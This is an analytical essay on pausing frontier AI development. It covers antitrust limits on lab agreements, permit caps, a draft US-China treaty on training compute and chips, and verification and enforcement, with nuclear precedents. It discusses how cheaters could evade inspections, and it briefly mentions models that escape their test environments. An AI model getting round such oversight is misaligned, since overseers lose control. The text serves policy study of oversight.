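A price of 55 would also attract newcomers. The four firms would want to keep them out to protect their profits, but also out of sincere concern that a newcomer might have worse safeguards. An outside observer would find it hard to tell which motive they were acting on.

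Unlike a cap on sales, a cap on training limits how capable the next model can be but lets companies sell as much use of their existing models as customers want. In the example, output would stay at 72 and the price at 28. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the firms would save money. If the four firms had each been spending 200 on training and all cut that in half, their joint profit after training costs would rise from 496 to 896. They might even lower prices, since they could use some of their training chips to serve customers instead.

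An agreement to delay finished models would be closer to a sales cap, because it would keep a better product off the market. A safety agreement should therefore restrict the training and release of models that might be dangerous, and let companies compete on the price and volume of any model evaluators have cleared.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement raises serious problems under the Act, because lawyers can describe such a deal as restricting output or slowing innovation. A training cap could also be described as slowing innovation. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars over a similar agreement. They had worked together on cleaner engines and agreed not to do better than the law required.

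Good intentions are a weak defense under antitrust law. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at the reason its members give. He thinks the companies should have discussed developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a side effect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had barred one another from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

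David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees that agreements to slow down face serious antitrust problems. He argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the end, because people can buy very little in a ruined economy. The law also allows some restrictions between competitors if a legitimate joint project needs them. But the companies would have to show that the danger is real and that a less restrictive agreement would not be enough. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame, warns that companies could also face charges of conspiring to keep quality low if they agreed *not* to adopt certain safety measures.

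Paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) and Google. They allege that the executives' public statements on September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They may struggle to prove there was an agreement, since executives who praised the same essay could still each be deciding independently whether to slow down.

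Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging". He suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead.

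Officials from both parties think genuine safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, argues that the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks. A similar statement could cover warnings about a model that has learned to escape its test environment. It is less clear that the statement would cover an agreement on when to release the next model, which pacing requires.

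Companies can reduce their legal uncertainty by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it would challenge them, but a favorable answer does not stop customers from suing. Congress has passed a law that protects joint research, though Holland & Knight consider the protection only partial. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that antitrust policy can allow joint safety testing and information sharing without giving up its core principles. According to aicentral, in *The "Safety" Cartel*, the International Center for Law & Economics has proposed that regulators leave research collaborations alone if their market share is below 25 percent. This would do little for an agreement to slow down, because such an agreement has to include most of the leading developers to work.

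### Limits under public supervision

The legal problem mostly disappears if the government sets the limit, because each company then obeys a rule and doesn't need to make a deal with its rivals. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to stop AI systems from entirely taking over their own improvement, along with broader measures to pace development. States could add stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Thezvi supports much of this but doubts it is strong enough. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but told the public very little.

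A public limit can also let the government collect the extra profit. Suppose the government in the example sells 45 permits, one for each unit of output. Each permit lets a firm sell for 55 a unit that costs 10 to make, so firms would pay up to 45 per permit, and competitive bidding could raise up to 2,025. Buyers would still pay the higher price, but the government could return the permit revenue to them. Together, buyers and the treasury would have 3,037.5, more than the 2,592 that buyers had before the cap. The firms would lose the 1,296 they used to earn, so they might prefer an exemption.

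Newcomers could also bid for the permits. They would not bring the price down while the cap stayed at 45, but they would stop the four original firms from dividing the permits among themselves at a low price. The government could raise the cap once evaluators were satisfied that the danger had passed, whereas a cartel would want to keep it at 45.

A government may use these powers badly. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, as The New Indian Express recalls. The leading AI companies could do this by supporting tests so expensive that no newcomer could afford them. Lawmakers could limit that by paying for the tests from the permit revenue and by exempting models too weak to be dangerous. They would also need to separate the body that sets the cap from the one that spends the money, because a treasury that depends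 on permit sales has its own reason to keep permits scarce.

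## Limits on chips, training and research, and how they would be checked

A treaty could set limits that bind AI companies in every country, which no single government can do. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted a detailed example that would stop progress toward superintelligence but let people keep using the AI they already have. They accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

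### What the draft would forbid

The main limits are on training compute and on the number of chips anyone may keep together. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into making a model. The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
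| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance and monitoring |
| Training a model with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together or linked | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

These limits are strict by the standards of existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the training limit. Developers seldom publish training figures for their largest models, but the leading models of 2026 are almost certainly far above it.

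Other proposals set higher caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one that would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two, including Aguirre's, that would allow up to 10²⁷. Scher et al. chose a low cap because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

A developer who wanted to train a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show officials all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars could allow larger runs.

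The Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, would set policy and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body. This body would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The proposal starts with two members because no halt could work without them and a small council can decide quickly. Other countries might join later.

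The draft relies on existing models being fairly harmless. According to the August 2025 text, running those models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to supervise what people use it for, which requires more invasive checks than a cap on training. AI systems already do some of that work, so a treaty signed today would probably have to control the use of AI more than the 2025 text does.

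### Why a cap on computing leads to a ban on research

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ after t years. This reaches 10²² when 3ᵗ = 100, so t = log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. After that, anyone could train a model as capable as those the treaty now forbids without asking for approval.

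The same trend undermines the limit on chips. Under the draft, anyone could keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers use to save time. If 16 of them ran continuously at half that speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, they would take about 15 days and four years.

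| Years of algorithmic progress | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4.2 | 10²² | 7.3 days |

Governments could respond by lowering the limits every year, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. The paper argues that this is probably impossible and would be wrong in any case. Progress may also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

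The draft therefore also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

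The boundary would be hard to draw, because a method that lets a hospital train a good diagnostic model on few patient records might also make general-purpose models cheaper to train. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. A 1979 lawsuit over a magazine's plan to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped the case.

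Scher, who co-wrote the draft, later guessed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that under a ban, criminal penalties and social stigma would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years would become 42 at 10 percent and about 420 at 1 percent.

This calculation is optimistic because a tenth of the researchers would probably make more than a tenth of the progress if they worked on the best ideas first. The threat of prison also wouldn't deter AI systems that do research, although it might deter the people running them. But if the ban limited improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the 100-fold reduction would take about 11 years, so even an imperfect ban could cause a long delay.

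### Finding the chips

To enforce a limit on computing, governments have to track new chips, find existing ones and check that declared chips are used only for permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding existing chips is the part most likely to fail as the limits get lower.

New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and three firms make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's chip industry is growing, so the treaty would depend on Chinese factories admitting inspectors too. Taiwan could take part without signing,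 as it already does with nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

American export controls offer a chance to practice verification, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out. Trying methods on exports would show which ones work before a treaty depends on them. Officials can already compare a buyer's declared use of its chips with its line of business, which hardly intrudes on the buyer. They could also ask a buyer to return a chip at short notice, to confirm that the buyer still has it, but this would be new and more intrusive.

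Each government would have 120 days to draw up a register of its existing chips, listing their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. But the register would include only the chips that the government reports. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, though intelligence agencies may know more.

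Satellites can help find large sites. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Below that size, data centers increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings in satellite images and electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public study. They also think a determined state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

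*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws lessons from nuclear inspection. The IAEA combines accounts of declared material with visits, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples. An AI treaty could copy most of these methods, but not environmental sampling, because a finished calculation leaves nothing in its surroundings like the uranium particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall.

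The draft allows 16 chips, far fewer than the 10,000 or so that outsiders can reliably find. The next table uses the same speed assumptions as before and ignores the losses from linking many chips.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |

A hidden site near the limit of what satellites can pick out could exceed the draft's cap in little more than a day. This would break the treaty but probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe, because many people already use stronger models. A run a hundred times larger would take nearly four months on the same chips, which gives informants and spies time to notice. Detection therefore works reasonably well as long as a dangerous model needs far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but it gets worse as better algorithms reduce the compute needed.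 The research ban therefore matters even to someone who cares only about chips.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a chip is still have to find out whether it is training a new model or running an old one. One method is to account for the hours it runs, but in a large data center even small gaps in the records matter. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, or 97 percent. The other 200,000 hours are enough for about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so a developer who used that many hours each month for secret training would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about six weeks.

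To confirm the records, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods that could help. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do, devices on the cables could record the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure power use to show whether the declared work accounts for all of it. These methods could reveal a great deal, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers solve several engineering problems.

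A simpler method is for inspectors to have operators install slow connections between groups of chips. The chips could still run a model but would be very inefficient at training one, because with current techniques, chips that train a model together must exchange much more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the site. The method would fail if someone found a way to train well over slow connections, so the draft also restricts research on that.

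| Method | What it can reveal or prevent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips that have gone missing | Usable now if states grant access |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centers | Usable now, but weak for small sites |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Mostly usable now, with uncertain success |
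| Slow connections between chips | Large-scale training | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to install it |
| Sensors and reruns of declared work | False or incomplete records | Unsolved technical problems; needs computers that both sides trust |
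| Security features built into new chips | The most detailed record of a chip's work | Two to five years to develop, then time to manufacture |

The time estimates come from Scher and Thiergart and, for the security features, from a 2024 report that Scher and colleagues cite. The estimates count from the start of serious work, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the security features more than a year after the estimate for them appeared. Some chips already have related features, which the UK's AI Security Institute has used in a pilot to test a model confidentially. Baker and colleagues suspect that skilled attackers could break these existing features.

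The draft therefore begins with human inspectors, who would have constant access to the chips at declared sites. Chips they could not check would stay off, because confirming that a machine is off is much easier than confirming what it is calculating. If verification methods did not improve, governments could still enforce the limit by switching off a lot of useful computing, but this would disrupt businesses and hospitals that depend on AI services.

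### Checking what researchers are doing

A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on large data centers, because many experiments need little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and the draft would let people keep twice as many chips unmonitored. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching people who test ideas that work only at large scale.

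Governments would have to watch the people as well as the chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, though the number could be as low as thousands or as high as tens of millions depending on whom one counts. His catalog contains 28 possible measures, some of which he admits may turn out to be undesirable. They include:

- interviews with researchers, which the researcher's own government could oversee
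- full-time auditors in companies that could easily do forbidden work, like the inspectors who have been stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978
- AI systems that read a company's research code and report only possible violations
- monitoring software on researchers' work computers
- official review of some research plans and papers before the work begins or the paper appears
- search warrants from an international judge
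- undercover operations that offer researchers a job in a fake secret project

Scher also suggests more research on lie detectors. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that there was no good evidence that they work for screening employees. Scher argues that a weak signal could still prompt a closer look, but in a large group with few violators, most of the people flagged would be innocent. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a test catches 80 percent of violators but wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag 16 violators and 1,998 innocent people.

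Whistleblowers may be more useful, because a large secret project needs many people to stay quiet. If each insider independently had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, a project with 200 insiders would have a 63 percent chance of exposure (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), while one with 20 would have about a 10 percent chance. The draft offers informants asylum for themselves and their families, and Scher proposes rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants on financial crime more than $2 billion since 2010. A state could still choose loyal staff and threaten them, and AI systems could replace some of the staff who might have talked.

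If informants or spies point to a suspicious site, the draft allows a challenge inspection, a search at short notice. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. The other country would then have reason for suspicion but could not look inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand similar inspections, which the host has no right to refuse, but no state has ever demanded one.

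### How separate checks add up

Several weak checks can be strong together. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them catches a violation is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the chance that the first check catches it, and so on. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: chip security features, devices that read the data between chips, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁶). The 30 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these chances.

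The formula is too optimistic if the checks share a weakness. Interviews and whistleblowers both fail if everyone involved is loyal or afraid. Several technical checks could fail together if the same compromised supplier made their parts.

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a shared weakness defeats all six checks. For each check to still succeed 30 percent of the time overall, it must succeed 40 percent of the time when the weakness is absent (0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3). The chance that at least one check succeeds is then 0.75 × (1 − 0.6⁶), or about 72 percent. Adding more checks with the same weakness could never raise it above 75 percent. Adding one without that weakness would help more, such as an inspection team with its own equipment from a different supplier.

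A cheater can also choose where to cheat. If inspectors would catch 88 percent of violations in declared data centers but only 30 percent in hidden ones, a sensible cheater would build a hidden one. As Baker and colleagues point out, the overall chance of detection is then roughly that of the weakest part, here 30 percent. That is just below the 32 percent that made cheating unattractive in the payoff example near the start. Adding inspectors at declared sites would not raise the overall chance. The money would do more good in the search for hidden sites, though that search is less likely to produce clear results.

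### What powers the checks create

The treaty would give officials new powers over property, people and information.

| Area | What officials could do | Restraints in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Enter them, monitor their chips, switch off chips that they cannot check, approve chip sales and cap production | Owners keep their property; sensitive sites may get less intrusive checks |
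| Researchers | Decide which topics are off limits, interview specialists, track their employment and punish violations | Applied research stays legal; home governments may oversee interviews |
| Secrets | Read training code and data, and keep a list of the world's larger chip clusters | Inspectors may not take data away from training sites; officials must log access to data |

The United States and China would gain the most. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered, so that each could judge for itself. Other countries would have to report their chips and large training runs, but would have no similar right to see what the two powers declared. They would also need the council's permission to buy or sell chip-making equipment, so two foreign governments could prevent a country such as India from building its own chip industry.

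Engineers could reduce some of this access with a sealed computer that both sides have examined, as Baker and colleagues propose. A company would load its model, code and data, the inspectors would load their test, and the computer would output only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". The inspectors would learn whether the company had complied but not how its model works. This protects secrets much better than the draft, which lets officials read the code. But it wouldn't limit the authority of whoever decides what counts as a pass, and it depends on hardware that still needs development.

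Some tools for checking compliance would also let officials punish violations. The draft mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it could not confirm that their owners were complying. Disabling chips would be a much faster response to a violation than sanctions, but it could also shut down hospitals and banks that run on the same chips. Anyone who stole access to the shutdown controls could also disable the chips.

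### Would the treaty enable authoritarian rule?

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse central control of AI infrastructure, supervision of training and tracking of researchers. It could, for example, accuse a critical professor of forbidden research or withhold chips from a company that supported the opposition. China's government would help run the system from the start, and the restrictions could last for decades.

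They reply that without a halt, a private company would probably build superintelligence, perhaps with government help and with little public oversight. If its builders managed to control it, perhaps 1 to 10 people would command the most powerful technology in history, and it might never be possible to remove them. A halt would prevent that and give societies time to build better institutions. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites, restrict nuclear research and conduct extensive surveillance, and that joint control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

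The comparison with an unregulated race is fair, because the winner could gain even more power than the treaty's officials would. But the figure of 1 to 10 is a guess about who would be in charge, based on the assumption that courts, employees and governments would not step in before the company finished.

The reply also assumes that the builders could control a superintelligence, which the authors think is unlikely on the present course. They think it more likely that nobody would control it and humanity would die out. Someone more optimistic about control has more reason to fear those 1 to 10 people, but less reason to want a decades-long halt. The reply is most persuasive for people who are unsure whether control will succeed, because they have reason to fear both dangers, and a halt would reduce both.

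The reply also compares the treaty only with a race that has little public oversight. Governments could instead supervise the largest data centers and put strong public controls on the companies that use them, without policing research. This would be less intrusive but would gain less time if algorithms kept improving. The precedents don't resolve the dispute either. American surveillance shows that a democracy can acquire such powers, which is part of what worries the critics.

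A weakness of the objection is its assumption that all of the treaty's powers are equally dangerous. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to register. Inspecting large data centers looks much like inspecting nuclear plants, which democracies have done for decades without becoming dictatorships.

The objection is much stronger against the limits on research, because those govern what people may study, teach and publish, and officials could change what is restricted. Governments would also be tempted to expand their powers whenever the existing ones failed. If secret research kept reducing the number of chips needed for training, governments would have to lower the chip limit, search more buildings and question more people to get the same assurance.

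Governments could lower the risk by first inspecting the chips in large data centers, and by making any power over researchers expire after a few years unless legislatures renewed it. Independent courts would have to hear appeals from researchers and companies. However, a state that expected the research ban to lapse could prepare to race as soon as it did. Legislative renewal and court appeals would also do little to protect researchers in China, which would be one of the two countries in charge, because its courts and legislature answer to the ruling party.

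## Punishing violations

Suppose inspectors find that a country has broken a treaty by training a forbidden model in an undeclared data center. The other parties could respond in several ways, listed from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Who decides | How fast it works | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Diplomats or the treaty's council | Days to weeks | The accused state, by stalling |
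| Loss of benefits | The states or body that supply them | Hours for online AI services, longer for other help | A supplier that carries on supplying |
| Chip embargo | The few countries that make AI chips and chip-making machines | Months or years, because existing chips keep running | A major producer that carries on selling |
| Economic sanctions | The UN Security Council for all states, or each government for its own trade | Usually months or years | Any of the Council's five permanent members, but only for UN sanctions |
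| Disruption of the project | The treaty's council, or a state acting alone | Possibly hours | A council member with a veto, but nobody if a state acts alone |

Consultation is worth the time because some apparent breaches will be bookkeeping errors, but a guilty state can keep training AI models while diplomats talk. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure. Losing that access would hurt a country that rents its computing from abroad, but would hardly affect the United States or China, which would supply most of the infrastructure.

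An embargo weakens a violator's next project more than its current one. A state with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four months without buying another chip. The threat of an embargo works only on countries that still have trade to lose. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withhold. Embargoes and sanctions can also enrich the countries that impose them, because their companies may take over the target's customers. This gives governments a reason to exaggerate violations.

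The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets the coalition disrupt a project if other pressure fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded their institute, had written more bluntly in 2023 that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*).

### What happens when the penalty is blocked or late

The compliance condition from the start, G < p × (S + B), assumes that the other parties punish every violator they catch in time. In the payoff example, the other country punished the cheater by restarting its own AI program, which needs nobody's permission but ends the agreement. Suppose the parties want to save the agreement and instead use sanctions and lost benefits that cost the cheater the same 2.2. They now have to agree to impose them. If d is the chance of detection and r is the chance that a penalty follows, the condition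 becomes

G < d × r × (S + B)

Suppose inspectors catch 88 percent of violations, as six independent checks did in the earlier example. If a penalty always followed, a cheater would expect to lose 0.88 × 2.2 = 1.94, more than the 0.7 it hoped to gain. If vetoes blocked three penalties out of four, it would expect to lose only 0.88 × 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.48, so cheating would be worthwhile. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss to 0.55, still less than the gain. The parties would do better to work on the voting rule than on detection, since 88 percent detection is enough if a penalty follows at least 37 percent of the time.

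A late penalty can fail in the same way. Suppose inspectors are certain to find a secret project within 12 months and are equally likely to find it at any point in that period. A penalty helps deter cheating only if it takes effect before the cheater catches up with the leader. In Gan's model, the longer the pause has lasted, the less time the cheater needs to do so. To deter the cheater, the penalty must still take effect in time in at least 32 percent of cases.

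| Length of the pause before the breach | Time the cheater needs | Longest delay between discovery and an effective penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8.2 months |
| One year | 8.6 months | 4.8 months |
| Two years | 5.7 months | 1.9 months |

After two years, the parties would have less than two months to study the evidence, vote and make the penalty effective, and few international bodies have ever worked that fast.

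### The Baruch Plan

American officials faced this problem in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and expected the Soviet Union to build its own. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the negotiations that followed for lessons about technologies such as AI.

The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal for a plan. The committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspecting national nuclear programs would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a UN body that would own the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and reactor that could contribute to a bomb. It would license and inspect safer activities, such as national power plants.

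Having one owner would simplify inspection. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other such plant would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch changed it. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he added punishment. The text of his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five violations that should carry penalties fixed in advance:

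- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing the Authority's property or a plant it had licensed
- deliberately interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its license

Under the Baruch Plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch thought that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. The punishment could include an atomic attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

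The United States would meanwhile keep its bombs. It would reduce its arsenal in stages, after each new part of the control system was working, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But the plan began with a survey of uranium supplies, including those of the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn Soviet secrets from the survey, then abandon the plan and keep their bombs. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and their scientific progress, and that the plan made them show both before the United States decided whether to play.

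Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counterproposal. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The offer was unacceptable to the United States because it would have had to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb.

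The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition. Soviet officials also feared that inspectors would reveal targets for an attack, and that any international authority would in practice be American because US allies dominated the UN. These fears had some basis. Several American generals favored attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and one military analyst later proposed threatening it with atomic strikes unless it accepted the Baruch Plan.

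On December 31, 1946, the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan went no further because it still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

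Baruch had made the veto his main issue, but delegates privately called that clause "unrealistic", according to TIME's *international faces to the sun*. Acheson thought the veto hardly mattered because the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, and a veto in the Council could not stop other countries from fighting. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and doubt that any voting rule would have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

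This case shows that the order of the steps can favor one side as much as the voting rule can. A treaty that made China reveal its data centers while American companies kept training larger models would repeat the mistake. But a single case from the start of the Cold War doesn't show that a similar plan for AI must fail.

### Nuclear inspections and the two classes of state

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. Governments ended up with something like partial enforcement for nuclear technology. They founded the IAEA in 1957 without giving it ownership of anyone's uranium, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

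The treaty divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they tested them before 1967. They promise to negotiate toward disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline or penalty. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

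Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and they leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves material between visits. They try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which they take to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material could go almost directly into a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within about a month. The inspection schedule therefore depends on how quickly a state could build a bomb, and negotiators of an AI treaty would need a similar estimate for AI.

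If inspectors find a violation, the case goes to the IAEA's 35-country board, which can declare a breach by majority vote, with no country holding a veto. But the board can do little more than withdraw technical help and report the case to the Security Council. UN sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Each permanent member can therefore block sanctions against itself or its friends, and the permanent members are the same five countries that are allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

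North Korea is the clearest failure. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration, and in 1993 the IAEA board reported it to the Security Council, which only urged it to comply. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for some years, but collapsed. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and the board reported it again a month later. The Council imposed no sanctions over its nuclear program until October 2006, 44 months after the second report and five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. Inspectors had warned early enough, but China, North Korea's main trading partner, had resisted stronger measures. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

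Libya's disarmament was a success, though a complicated one. Libya had secretly bought equipment to enrich uranium and had faced years of sanctions, mostly over terrorism. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment of equipment. Two months later Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons program, American aircraft took away key parts, and inspectors checked what remained. Historians disagree about whether the sanctions, the interception or the recent invasion of Iraq mattered most, and Libya also expected trade and better relations in return. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. A violator has less reason to disarm if it doubts that it will be safe afterwards.

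### How AI differs from nuclear material

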